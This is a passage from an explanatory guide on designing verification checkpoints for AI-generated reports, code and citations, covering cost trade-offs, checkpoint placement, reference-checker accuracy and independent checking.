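A checkpoint may be worth its cost for only some reports, even when the average error rate seems to justify checking them all. Suppose that three quarters of the institute's reports are routine summaries with an error rate of 0.2%, and the rest are complicated comparisons with an error rate of 7.4%. The overall rate is still 2%. But the summaries are below the 0.4% break-even rate, so the institute loses about $8 on each one it checks. Skipping them would save about $12,000 a year.

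*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) supports this kind of targeting. In its model, a group of AI workers votes on an answer, and a verifier can replace the majority's answer with its own. The benefit of checking a vote is the majority's chance of being wrong minus the verifier's, so a check does harm when the verifier is more likely to be wrong. If all checks cost the same, moving them to the votes where the benefit is largest leaves fewer errors.

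To leave the summaries unchecked, the institute would have to be confident that they were safe and would remain so. If a model update raised their error rate to 5% for one month, not checking that month's 125 summaries would cost about $23,000 more than checking them, nearly twice the $12,000 the institute saves in a year by skipping the checks. Spending the $12,000 protects the institute against a change it might not notice in time, and spares the staff from sorting reports into safe and risky ones.

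### One check or a thousand

So far the calculation has left out the time readers spend checking for themselves. If 1,000 readers of a report each spend two minutes looking up a figure or a reference, they spend about 33 hours in total. An editor might do a more thorough check in 30 minutes, which takes less time overall if more than 15 readers would otherwise check the report themselves. At $60 an hour, the editor's check would cost the institute $30 instead of $10, but the checkpoint would still save about $43 a report.

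The comparison favors the checkpoint by assuming that every reader would otherwise have checked. If only one in ten did, they would still spend more than three hours. The comparison also assumes that readers stop checking once the institute has done it. Some should continue, because about 0.43% of the institute's published reports would still be faulty, compared with 2% without the checkpoint.

A reader can apply Deming's rule to that remaining risk. Suppose a check would take her two minutes, worth $1, and would reveal any error. She should then check if a mistake would cost her more than about $230 ($1 divided by 0.43%), compared with $50 without the checkpoint. Someone reading out of general interest can rely on the institute, but an investor about to put $100,000 into a company should still look up the figures.

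A thousand readers together are more likely than one editor to notice a particular mistake. If each has a 1% chance of noticing it, at least one almost certainly will. But on average about 100 people will have read the report by then, and some may have already acted on the mistake. The reader who notices it also may not tell the institute.

### Why a firm may release unchecked work

The institute's accounts leave out the readers' 33 hours and most of the losses readers suffer from a wrong figure. A publisher that counts only its own costs may therefore reject a checkpoint that would be a net benefit overall.

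*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that this problem will get worse as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can work with broad autonomy across many tasks. In the paper's model, every task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. A firm automates a task when that costs less than a human worker's wage. It verifies the result only if that costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for safety.

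Automation gets cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verification is

*w* × *t* / *S*

where *w* is the expert checker's wage, *t* is how long an error takes to come to light, and *S* is the checker's experience. A programmer learns of some coding errors in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to reveal itself. The model counts that waiting time as a cost because the person who approved the work remains responsible for it. Experience shortens the job, but people acquire it slowly, and the most experienced may demand wages that rise faster than their speed.

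More and more tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Firms that check this work fall behind competitors that don't, so releasing it unchecked becomes more profitable. Catalini and colleagues add that automation may shrink the future supply of checkers, since junior staff become experts partly by doing the routine work that AI now takes over.

*NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of AI-driven discovery, describes a similar bottleneck from a simpler starting point. If a firm checks everything it produces, the number of items it can afford is its budget divided by the combined cost of generating and checking one. Suppose a draft costs 50 cents, a check costs $10 and the budget is $10,500, which pays for 1,000 reports. Making the drafts free would add only 50 reports, while halving the cost of the check would add about 900.

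The incentive to skip checks is plausible, but the claim that the gap must keep widening rests more on assumptions than on data. Catalini and colleagues take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given. They let computing power grow without limit while human experience limits verification, so the widening gap is largely built into the model. They acknowledge that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are far easier to check than to produce. Cheap automated checks like those in VeriHarness might narrow the gap elsewhere. They reply that AI checkers tend to share the blind spots of the AI they check, but they assume the size of that penalty rather than measure it.

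The evidence they cite is indirect. They cite research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits their account of disappearing junior jobs, but it doesn't show that anyone is checking less. They also mention the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading briefly drove buyers out of the American stock market, and the property company Zillow's losses in 2021 from relying on a pricing algorithm. Both show how costly unchecked automation can be, but not how common it is. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article for MIT's business school, writes that AI-generated code often ships without a full review, but doesn't say how often.

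Who bears the loss matters regardless of any forecast about AGI. Suppose a faulty report does $5,000 of harm, of which $4,800 falls on readers and $200 on the institute. A manager who counts only the institute's losses will correctly calculate, using the right-hand column of the table, that having no checkpoint saves $13.58 a report. When everyone's losses are counted, the left-hand column applies, and dropping the checkpoint wastes $63.22 a report.

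Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules and insurance that make firms pay for more of the harm they cause, which would make them willing to spend more on verification. Leaving aside the cost of building the checkpoint, the institute in this example would find it worth running once the law made the institute bear about a fifth of the harm.

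## Choosing where to put the checkpoint

A checkpoint that seems worthwhile can still achieve little if it is in the wrong place. If it comes too early, someone can add an error after the check. If it covers only the institute's website, a faulty report can still go out by email.

### Drawing the routes

The first step in planning is to draw every route from the AI system to the people its output affects. At the imaginary institute, an AI system drafts a report, an editor revises it and a graphic artist adds charts. An assistant loads the result into the publishing system and types a headline and short description. The publishing system then sends the report to the website, an email newsletter and a data feed that partner organisations copy.

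The planner marks where the routes join, where errors can still enter, and where mistakes become hard to reverse. The institute's routes all pass through the publishing system. Errors can enter at every step up to the headline and description. Mistakes become hard to reverse when the newsletter goes out, because the institute can correct its web page but cannot recall an email.

The checkpoint belongs at the last point that all the routes share before the step where an error would do serious harm. For the institute, that is after the assistant has typed the headline and description but before the publishing system sends anything out. The planner then has to look for routes that bypass the checkpoint, which are often missing from the drawing because people draw the process they are supposed to follow.

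Sometimes there is no single point that all the content passes through. Suppose the institute's newsletter team copies its text from a folder of drafts and never uses the publishing system. The institute could run the same check in both places, but someone would have to update both whenever the tests changed. It is usually simpler to have the newsletter team take its text from the publishing system.

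### Early or late

Errors are easier to fix when the check comes early. If the AI misreads a table while drafting, an editor can correct the one sentence that contains the wrong figure. Once that figure is also in two charts and the headline, someone has to redo all of them.

Late checks cover more but make it harder to locate the cause of a fault. *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly* (Chevalier and Wein, 1997) describes this pattern at a Hewlett-Packard factory. The first test measured each component on a circuit board separately, so staff could easily locate a fault, but the measurements were not very accurate. A later test simulated the board's working conditions and found subtler faults, but it needed more qualified staff, and even they could struggle to identify the source.

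Some faults are easy to find only at an early stage. Trippi's MIT master's thesis, *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning* (1968), gives the example of an assembly that is simple to test until workers add its outer casing. Similarly, if someone pastes a paragraph from an AI draft into a report without the links to its sources, a later checker can still read the claim but has to find the evidence again.

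For most publishers, though, errors introduced after drafting matter more than the cost of repairs. Suppose 30 of the institute's 40 faulty reports a year get their error from the AI draft and the other 10 from a chart or headline. A check straight after drafting would stop 80% of the 30, so the institute would publish 16 faulty reports. The same check just before release would stop 80% of all 40, leaving 8. At $5,000 per published error, the late check would prevent another $40,000 of losses a year. Early repairs might cost $20 each instead of $50, but that would save only about $1,100 a year. The early check would cost less overall only if late repairs cost more than about $1,265 each.

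The institute could also use both checks. If the early check finds only errors that the late check would have caught anyway, its one benefit is to prevent people from working on drafts that will fail. It would stop 1.2% of all drafts, so a $10 check would pay for itself if each failure otherwise wasted more than about $830 of later work. A chart and a headline don't cost that much, but a translation might. An automated check costing $1.50 would pay for itself if each failure otherwise wasted more than $125.

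### Inspection along a production line

Operations researchers have studied this choice since the 1960s. In their standard problem, a product passes through a line of manufacturing stages, any of which may add a defect, and the factory has to decide where to inspect and how many items to check.

*Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (Lindsay and Bishop, 1964) showed that the total of inspection and scrap costs is lowest at an "extreme-point solution", where the factory inspects either every item or none after each stage. Its method finds the cheapest plan when the factory must maintain a set quality level, or when the cost of shipping defective goods rises in proportion to their number. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* (White, 1966) reached the same answer, under certain conditions, for a factory that replaces defective items with good ones. Both results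 extend the all-or-none rule from one delivery of parts to a whole production line.

*A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies in discrete-part manufacturing* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006) classifies 58 inspection papers by their assumptions. It confirms that both early models have a single unbranched line, one type of defect that occurs at a constant rate, and inspectors who never make mistakes.

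Even with the all-or-none result, a line with 48 stages has about 281 trillion possible combinations of checks. Trippi adapted a method of White's that treats the line as a road map. The "distance" between two stages is what the factory would spend if it inspected at both and nowhere in between, including repairs and the work wasted on items already beyond repair. A computer can find the shortest route from start to finish using only about 1,200 of these distances, and the stops on that route are the places to inspect.

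In Trippi's main example, each of the 48 stages ruined 2% of items beyond repair and left a repairable defect in another 5%. Each stage cost 20 cents per item, and the factory lost $20 on every defective item it shipped.

| Inspection plan | Cost per 1,000 items |
|---|---|
| No checks | $19,386 |
| One check, after the last stage | $4,548 |
| Best two checks | $3,775 |
| Best four checks (cheapest plan) | $3,580 |
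| Ten checks, spaced roughly evenly | $3,740 |

The single check at the end saved 94% as much as the best four checks. This supports the institute's choice of one late checkpoint, but Trippi's factory needed inspection far more, because about 97% of its products would have been defective without any checks. The exact positions hardly mattered, since four ways of spacing six checks differed in cost by less than 0.1%.

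When Trippi made each stage more expensive than the last, rising from 15 cents to $2.50 per item, the cheapest plan changed to one with 18 checks, which cost $4,551. The best plan with two checks cost $12,443 because the factory was doing expensive work on items that were already ruined. An organisation that sends AI drafts on to lawyers or translators should therefore consider an early check as well as a late one.

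Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, dropped the assumption of perfect inspection and allowed for inspectors who miss defects or reject good items. They found that worse input does not always strengthen the case for a check. Each stage usually has one range of incoming quality in which the factory should inspect and one in which it should not, but there are exceptions. Similarly, if a new prompt spoiled nearly every draft, an AI team might spend less by fixing the prompt and starting again than by sorting the drafts with an unreliable check.

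Many later papers still assume perfect inspection, including 19 of the 43 post-1974 papers in Mandroli and colleagues' survey. Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues (2018), in *A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning*, call that assumption unrealistic. Only six of the 58 papers in the Mandroli survey cover general branching processes, in which one stage may feed several others. AI output often branches like this, so the results for a single line of stages are only a rough guide.

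Chevalier and Wein gathered large amounts of data at the Hewlett-Packard factory but still could not estimate their model's inputs well enough to calculate the best plan. They applied a simpler policy piecemeal instead, and their limited results suggest that it easily beat the factory's old one. Most publishers have less data than Hewlett-Packard did, so they will probably have to rely on the drawing and a rough calculation.

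### Closing the other routes

A well-placed check does nothing for items that bypass it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for controlling who can use or change stored information. One is complete mediation, which *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority". For a checkpoint, this means checking every change to what readers can see or what a system will do, however small or urgent.

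Bypassing the checkpoint is easiest to excuse when an edit is an emergency. Suppose someone notices a misplaced decimal point in a published report at 10 p.m., logs in and retypes the figure. If the publishing system checks only new reports, nobody checks the correction. The institute should check every saved edit as if it were a new item. It can still let staff take a report offline without a check, which limits the harm and gives them time to correct the text properly.

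Metadata is easier to overlook. It includes the headline, the description, the date and the hidden captions that describe images to blind readers. A search engine may show only the headline and description, so a false claim there can mislead people who never open the report. A checkpoint that tests only the body of the report would miss that claim.

A direct database write bypasses the publishing system. For example, an engineer might run a script to update a company's name in 300 old reports and accidentally change it inside quotations too. The institute can prevent this by giving only the checkpoint's account permission to write to the live database, so that engineers have to submit their changes like everyone else.

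Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend basing access on permission rather than exclusion. The publishing system should release a report only if a record shows that this exact version passed, instead of releasing everything that has no record of failure. If the checkpoint crashes overnight, a system that requires a pass releases no reports in the morning, and people soon notice. A system that blocks only recorded failures releases all the reports unchecked, and nobody realises.

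Finding the remaining bypasses takes deliberate effort, because people rarely stumble on them in ordinary work. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of asking whether a user named O'Hara could get access to a particular file. Checking his current permissions isn't enough, because he may be able to change them, or change who is allowed to change them. At the institute, an intern who cannot publish might manage the accounts of people who can.

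The institute could also run a program each night that looks up every report, headline and description on its website and looks for a record that it passed the check. Anything without a record probably bypassed the check. This finds accidental bypasses only after publication, and someone who evades the check deliberately might also forge the record.

### When an unchecked summary becomes a source

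A shared store needs its own checkpoint because people may use an entry long before anyone publishes it. An employee might copy the wrong notice period from the contract summary into a memo, and an AI system might then use the memo to prepare next year's budget. A colleague who later doubts the summary would find that the memo and the budget agree with it, although both are based on its mistake.

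Suppose the institute stores 100 AI-written summaries of official statistics, and each summary feeds ten reports. Two of the summaries are wrong, and every report that uses one repeats its error, so 20 of the 1,000 reports are faulty. A check costs $10 and catches 80% of errors, unless the checker relies on the summary that contains the error.

| Where the institute checks | Cost of checking | Faulty reports published, on average |
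|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | $0 | 20 |
| Summaries, before storage | $1,000 | 4 |
| Reports, against the stored summary | $10,000 | 20 |
| Reports, against the original statistics | $10,000 | 4 |

Checking the summaries costs a tenth as much as checking the reports. A wrong summary also causes ten times as much damage as a wrong report, so checking summaries breaks even at about a tenth of the error rate at which checking reports does.

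Comparing a report with the stored summary does not catch these errors, because the two agree. The checker has to compare the report with the original statistics, which probably takes longer, so the $10,000 in the last row may be too low.

Both checks leave an average of four wrong reports, but the errors are distributed differently. The storage check catches both wrong summaries about 64% of the time, so no report inherits an error. If it misses one summary, all ten reports that use that summary are wrong. Checking the reports against the original statistics gives the institute up to ten chances to notice the same mistake. After the first catch, it can correct the summary and any reports already published, provided it has recorded which reports used which summary.

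Checking a summary before it is stored keeps a mistake from multiplying. If someone summarised each of the ten faulty reports for the store, and each new summary was used in ten more reports, a single error would reach another 100. Reports still need a check before publication, since a writer can misquote a correct summary.

### Write-audit-publish

Data engineers have an established method, called write-audit-publish, for checking what enters a shared store. According to lakeFS, Netflix popularised it through a 2017 conference talk by Michelle Winters. vutr explains in *How does Netflix ensure the data quality* that Netflix writes new data to a hidden snapshot and tests it with an auditing tool. Users can see the snapshot only if it passes.

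AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, demonstrates the method with a home monitoring system that records room temperatures:

1. **Write.** The system saves new readings to a staging branch, a separate version of the table that ordinary users do not see. Some of them put the living room at around 100°C.
2. **Audit.** A program tests whether every reading is between −10°C and 50°C, the normal range for the device. A reading of 105°C fails, so the program filters out the bad readings and copies the valid ones to an audit branch.
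3. **Publish.** The system moves the main branch forward to match the audit branch. Charts drawn from the main branch now include the new readings without the impossible ones.

A wrong reading of 30°C would have passed. Write-audit-publish keeps data hidden until it has been tested, but it doesn't make a weak test catch more errors.

AWS compares write-audit-publish with checking data as it enters the main table and diverting bad entries to a separate queue. The queue is simple to set up and makes valid data available immediately, which suits a table that only one program writes to. But when several programs write to the same table, each may apply slightly different rules. With write-audit-publish, they all write to the staging branch, and one audit covers everything. AWS, which sells tools for this work, acknowledges that this method takes more effort to build and that data reaches users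 later.

An audit can also compare new data with data already in the store. In a separate case study, AWS describes how the company Tubular Labs validates new data against its complete dataset before releasing it. The purchasing department could use such a comparison to find two summaries that give different notice periods for the same contract.

For the purchasing department, the method works only if nobody uses the staging area as a source. An AI assistant that can search all the company's files might find an unchecked summary there and quote it to an employee, so its search should include only the main branch.

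### Four kinds of output

The same procedure puts the checkpoint in different places for a court brief, a preprint (a research paper posted online before peer review), a news article and a software change.

| Output | Errors that enter late | Step that is hard to reverse | Place for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court brief | Rewrites close to the deadline | Filing | The complete brief, just before filing |
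| Preprint | Title and abstract typed into the upload form | Public posting | The complete submission, before posting |
| News article | Headlines, captions and phone alerts | First alert or publication | The system that sends out both articles and alerts |
| Software change | Conflicts with other programmers' changes | Release to users | The combined version, just before release |

Lawyers often revise a brief until the last hour, so a check of the first draft may not apply to the version they file. The Louisiana lawyer's clerk checked an earlier draft, but the lawyer then filed the chatbot's rewrite without reading it. A firm could check all the citations a day before the deadline, while errors are still easy to fix, and use the final check mainly for passages that have changed since.

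A laboratory may have no point of its own that every paper passes through, because any co-author can upload one. It can create such a point by sending all its preprints through a single account. The final check should include the upload form, since many readers look only at the title and abstract entered there. Preprint servers usually keep the original version available after a correction, so a mistake can stay in circulation for years.

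A newsroom has less time, and its shortest text, the phone alert, may be its riskiest, because an editor can send it before the article is finished and cannot take it back. If alerts go out through a separate tool, a checkpoint for articles will not cover them. The newsroom could move both into one system, but alerts would then be slower.

A software team can usually undo a bad release by restoring the previous version, but it may not be able to recover data the faulty program deleted. Two changes can each pass the tests alone and fail together, so the compulsory tests should run on the combined version. Programmers can also run the same tests on their own copies first. This takes little effort, and a programmer who has just written a faulty line will probably find it faster than a colleague searching the combined version.

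## Choosing what the checkpoint tests and who or what runs it

Even a well-placed checkpoint catches only the errors its tests look for. A program that checks only whether references exist will pass a report whose references are real but irrelevant. The designer has to decide what each test should establish, and then whether a fixed rule, an AI model or an expert can establish it. A fixed rule is an instruction that a program carries out the same way every time, such as looking up an identifier in a database.

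### Five kinds of test

The table runs roughly from the easiest thing to establish to the hardest.

| What the test establishes | Example of an error it catches | Who or what can run it |
|---|---|---|
| The item is complete | A results table full of placeholder numbers | Fixed rules |
| Its sources exist | A reference to an invented article | Fixed rules, with a person for unclear cases |
| The sources support the claims | A real article that reports a different result | An AI model to find the passage, a person for doubtful cases |
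| The code or calculation runs correctly | A growth rate from the wrong formula | Fixed rules, using test cases from someone who knows the subject |
| The conclusion is sound | A claim about causes that the data cannot support | An expert |

It makes sense to run the quickest tests first, so that an expert doesn't spend an hour reviewing a draft with an empty table. But a draft that passes one test can easily fail the next.

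Completeness is worth testing, even if it may sound obvious. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists 20 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027 and ten from the preprint server arXiv that were visibly unfinished. Some had blanks or "TBD" where results should be, and others had notes telling the author to replace made-up results with real ones. One paper's tables carried the note "All values are simulated placeholder results". Shah found the papers with an automated search and then excluded many ambiguous matches by hand. A rule that searches for such phrases takes almost no computing power, but it won't catch someone who deletes the note and keeps the invented numbers.

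Checking a calculation takes more than confirming that the program runs. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI tools for scientific work, that AI-written code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm. Suppose a company's sales go from 100 to 150 and then to 75. A program that averages the two yearly changes, +50% and −50%, reports no change overall, although sales have fallen by a quarter. A test case with a known answer would expose the mistake, but whoever writes it has to understand growth rates.

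Whether a conclusion is sound is even harder to check, because there may be nothing to look up. A report might correctly state that people who took a training course earn more than people who didn't, and wrongly conclude that the course raised their pay, when better-paid staff might simply have been more likely to enrol. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that comparing an AI system's output with its sources verifies what the sources say but doesn't test the reasoning about them. Kong and colleagues find AI strongest on structured tasks that people can check externally, and much weaker on work that calls for scientific judgement. Both papers mostly gather other people's results, some from older models, so the limits they describe may have changed. For now, an expert should make the final decision on a conclusion that matters.

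Some organisations also test whether AI wrote the text. This is separate from checking accuracy, because knowing whether a person or an AI wrote something doesn't establish whether it is correct. The results also depend heavily on the detector's settings. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Stanford analysis of civil complaints in which changing one detector's threshold raised the share flagged as AI-written from roughly 10% to roughly 98%.

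### One citation in four steps

Suppose a draft at the imaginary institute states that a mentoring scheme cut staff turnover by 30%, citing a 2021 journal article with its DOI, a permanent identifier for published work. A checker can test the citation in four steps, each of which catches an error the earlier steps would miss.

| Step | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Look up the identifier | The DOI leads nowhere because the AI system invented it |
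| 2. Match the title and authors | The DOI is real but belongs to an article about crop disease |
| 3. Find the passage | The article is about mentoring but never mentions staff turnover |
| 4. Compare the passage with the claim | Turnover fell by 30% among new recruits at one warehouse, and the draft applies this to all staff |

The first step, looking up the DOI, achieves little by itself. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compares programs that check references, using a collection of 2,526 references, some genuine and the rest with one of 14 kinds of error. In the main comparison, a DOI lookup caught only 21.8% of the faulty references. An AI system can attach a real DOI to the wrong article. Many references, including more than half of the genuine ones in the collection, have no DOI to look up, so a missing DOI doesn't prove that a reference is faulty.

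The second step catches errors that would fool a well-informed reader. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing-education research, describes a reference with a real title and the correct venue but entirely the wrong authors. The list looked plausible because everyone on it was prominent in the field. A program that compares the reference with a bibliographic database would detect the mismatch immediately.

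For the third step, the checker needs the full text. A program can search it for an exact quotation or for "30%", and an AI model can look for a passage that makes the point in other words. If the article is paywalled and nobody has a copy, the checkpoint should record the claim as unchecked, even though the reference itself passed.

An AI model can also help with the fourth step by putting the passage beside the claim and pointing out differences. Whether a difference matters depends on the subject. A result from one warehouse might reasonably apply to a company's other warehouses, but probably not to its legal department.

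### Real cases and false law

*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a dispute over the payment of legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, shows what can go wrong when a correction doesn't reach the fourth step. In January 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief that they had revised with a generative AI tool. Five days later, their opponents pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law. The plaintiffs' side filed a corrected version the next day, but Vice Chancellor Will found that the new version had removed the quotation marks around erroneous statements of law and kept the inaccurate descriptions.

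Her example is *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real decision from 2002. The corrected brief still cited it for the principle that fiduciaries, such as company directors, almost always have financial stakes aligned with the organisations they serve. Will found no such principle in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of company funds for personal benefit.

*Perconti* would pass the first two steps, because the case exists and its details are easy to match. Before the correction, a program could also have searched the cited decisions for the quoted words and found them missing. The correction removed the quotation marks, so a program no longer had quotations to check, but the brief was no more accurate. To find the remaining errors, someone had to read the decisions and compare them with the claims.

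The partner who signed the brief insisted that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". Checking that *Perconti* exists could confirm the first claim about it, but not the second. Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) reports that the court fined him $2,500 in November 2026. He had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. The court did not sanction his firm, whose policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output.

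Such errors made up about a quarter of those in LawDistrict's analysis, so they need their own test. Will had seen the same problem a year earlier in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc* (2025), where a motion cited some authorities for points they did not support.

### Who checks references automatically

Machine-learning conferences have tried automatic reference checks on a large scale, partly because their own papers contained invented references. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, examined 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS conference. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that the company confirmed at least 100 fabricated citations in 51 papers, each of which at least three people had reviewed. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) counts at least 53 such papers, about 1% of those accepted.

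Some of these references were crude, including one that listed its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", which even a completeness rule could have caught. Naito cites a much higher estimate of one paper in twenty, but it also covers a second conference and includes references that were only probably invented. GPTZero was promoting a new citation checker, so it had a reason to publicise the problem, but its confirmed cases are still good evidence because anyone can look them up.

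The problem extends beyond NeurIPS. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper published in 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language technology. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that does not exist, and half of those papers came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences.

ICLR, which received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, ran an automatic check before publication. Its system extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web. ICLR (2026) acknowledges in its retrospective on the review process that the system had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged a genuine paper because the authors had translated its title into English. The conference therefore had at least three people look at every paper with flagged references.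 The organisers rejected papers only after confirming the fault by hand, and authors could appeal.

EMNLP adopted a similar arrangement with an outside supplier, GPTZero, which checks every entry in every submitted bibliography. Senior members of the programme committee examine whatever it flags. A single unverifiable reference may lead to rejection and a ban on the authors' future submissions. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the ACL conference, also rejected papers with invented references, about 100 according to Downes (2026). It then required these papers to go through the normal resubmission process.

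At ICLR and EMNLP, then, the software only flags papers, and people decide whether to block them. The two together form a checkpoint.

Preprint servers and courts seem to rely more on penalties and on other people noticing unchecked AI output. arXiv may suspend authors for a year if they submit it, according to CERN Courier (2026). In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the opposing lawyers did the checking.

### How accurate the reference checkers are

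ICLR did not quantify its false alarms, so the best figures come from studies of individual tools. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that a checker flagged 94 of 100 confirmed fabricated references from NeurIPS papers. This is a good catch rate, but the test included no genuine references, so it did not measure how often the checker flags those by mistake.

Studies of citation checking regularly find false alarms. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a second check found that 8 of 75 supposedly invented citations were real, although an AI model with web search made that judgement too. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as fabricated. The other 434 were not all false alarms, because the researchers counted only fabrications they could prove, but someone still had to examine them. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova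 and Mayr (2026) tried five available tools, which misread references, lacked information about some papers and gave inconsistent results.

Kim and colleagues measured both rates for many checkers on the same references. The last column of the table applies their rates to a batch with 2% faulty references, a share they consider realistic for a conference.

| Checker | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Faulty references per 100 flags |
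|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no lookups | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no lookups | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no lookups | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, free to use a lookup tool | 99.0% | 43.1% | 4 |
| Lookup tool first, Sonnet 4.6 for uncertain cases | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35 |

Opus and DeepSeek catch almost the same share of faulty references, but DeepSeek also flags most of the genuine ones. An editor would have to check nearly 40 references flagged by DeepSeek for each real error found.

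When Kim and colleagues let Sonnet decide how to use a database lookup tool, its false alarm rate rose to more than three times the rate without the tool. Models in this kind of set-up tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, but real papers are often missing from at least one database.

The last row of the table uses the same model and lookup tool in a fixed order. The tool compares each reference with the databases and marks it as verified, faulty or uncertain. Only the uncertain ones go to the AI model. The low false alarm rate is encouraging, but Kim and colleagues developed the lookup tool alongside their list of error types, so they treat the result as an upper limit on what to expect elsewhere. Most of the faulty references were artificial, and the main collection came from machine-learning papers in English. The tests covered only the checking of reference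 details, which makes up the first two steps of the citation example.

A 3.7% false alarm rate per sound reference is still too high for automatic blocking, because a report has many references. If false alarms are independent, about 53% of reports with 20 sound references will have at least one false alarm. To keep the institute's false alarm rate at 5% of sound reports, the checker could flag only about one sound reference in 390. The institute should therefore have someone look at each flag before it stops the report, as ICLR did.

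The measured rates also change over time. In May 2026 Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of genuine references, and in September it wrongly flagged 15.4% on the same collection. Changing only the wording of the instructions moved a model's false alarm rate by between 10 and 37 percentage points. An organisation therefore has to test the model and instructions it uses, and retest them periodically. A newer model may well do better, but the organisation can't tell by how much from someone else's test.

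GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of genuine references in the main collection and 75.9% of those from 2024 and 2025, many of which were published too late to be in its training data. An organisation that mostly cites recent papers should test its checker on them.

### AI reviewers of code

Many software teams now use AI tools to review proposed changes to code. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous, and two co-authors, 2026) examines 3,109 changes from a public collection of code written by AI agents. Among changes that received comments but no formal verdict, developers merged (accepted into the shared code) 68.37% of those reviewed only by people and 45.20% of those reviewed only by automated tools.

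This gap does not show that the tools were less accurate, because a reviewer who correctly exposes bad code also lowers the merge rate. The projects may also have differed. Of the changes that only tools reviewed, 20% were still open, compared with 10% of those that people reviewed, perhaps because nobody was paying much attention to the tool-reviewed changes.

The study has more direct, though still limited, evidence about the comments themselves. The researchers counted the comments about serious matters, such as crashes, security and performance, on 98 abandoned changes that only tools had reviewed. On 59 of those changes, no more than 30% of the comments were about such matters. The researchers identified these comments partly by keyword, so they may have missed useful ones. They also didn't examine the comments on merged changes, which could have been just as noisy, so the link they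 draw between noise and abandonment is unproven.

Chowdhury and Ferdous cite an earlier study which found that developers acted on 60% of comments from people but only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from automated tools. A comment that nobody acts on has no effect, even if developers were wrong to ignore it. They recommend using such tools for narrow checks, such as security faults, and requiring a person's approval before a merge. In their data, the tools never approved or rejected a change by themselves, so the tools could have served as a checkpoint only with a person or a separate rule that could block the merge.

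### What makes a check independent

A model that checks its own output tends to repeat its errors. Suppose its training data contained the wrong founding date for a company, and the model writes that date in a report. If the institute asks it whether the date is right, its answer will be based on the same training data and will confirm the error. Asking ten times would not help because, as Liu and colleagues explain, a model that training has consistently taught an error will reproduce it in every sample. They also cite research from 2024 in which models often reasoned worse after trying to correct themselves without outside feedback. Newer models may be better at this, but re-reading brought only a small improvement in Ahuja's tests on financial documents.

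Self-checking can still catch slips, such as a total that does not match the column above it, but treating it as a full check does harm. Suppose 10 of the institute's 40 faulty reports a year contain a false fact that the model learned in training. If the model checks its own reports and catches 80% of the other 30 but none of these 10, it stops 24 and lets 16 through, twice as many as the checkpoint in the earlier examples lets through.

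A check is independent when its mistakes have different causes from the model's. The most reliable way to achieve this is to give the checker different evidence. For example, a checker who compares a company's founding date with the company register can catch an error in the date, but one who compares it with a summary the model wrote earlier would only find the same error repeated.

Checking with a different method can help for a similar reason. In Kim and colleagues' tests, almost every AI model had the most trouble detecting swapped authors and slightly altered titles, because catching them without a lookup requires an exact memory of the paper. A program that compares the reference with a database record, letter by letter, doesn't rely on memory.

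Using a different model is easier to arrange but probably gives less protection, because models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. The models that struggled with swapped authors came from several companies. Chowdhury and Ferdous note that code review tools often lack even this separation and review code from the same provider.

A check can be independent of the AI model and still be inaccurate, so the designer has to look for both qualities. A DOI lookup has nothing in common with the model that wrote the references, yet it missed nearly four fifths of the faulty ones.

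### When to send an item to a person

A checkpoint needs a third verdict besides pass and fail, because many tests end without a clear answer. The lookup tool in Kim and colleagues' study gave an uncertain result for 14% of references and caught 99.2% of the faulty ones among the rest. When the researchers counted every uncertain reference as valid, the catch rate fell to 82%. Almost all the faulty references that got through were ones with uncertain results.

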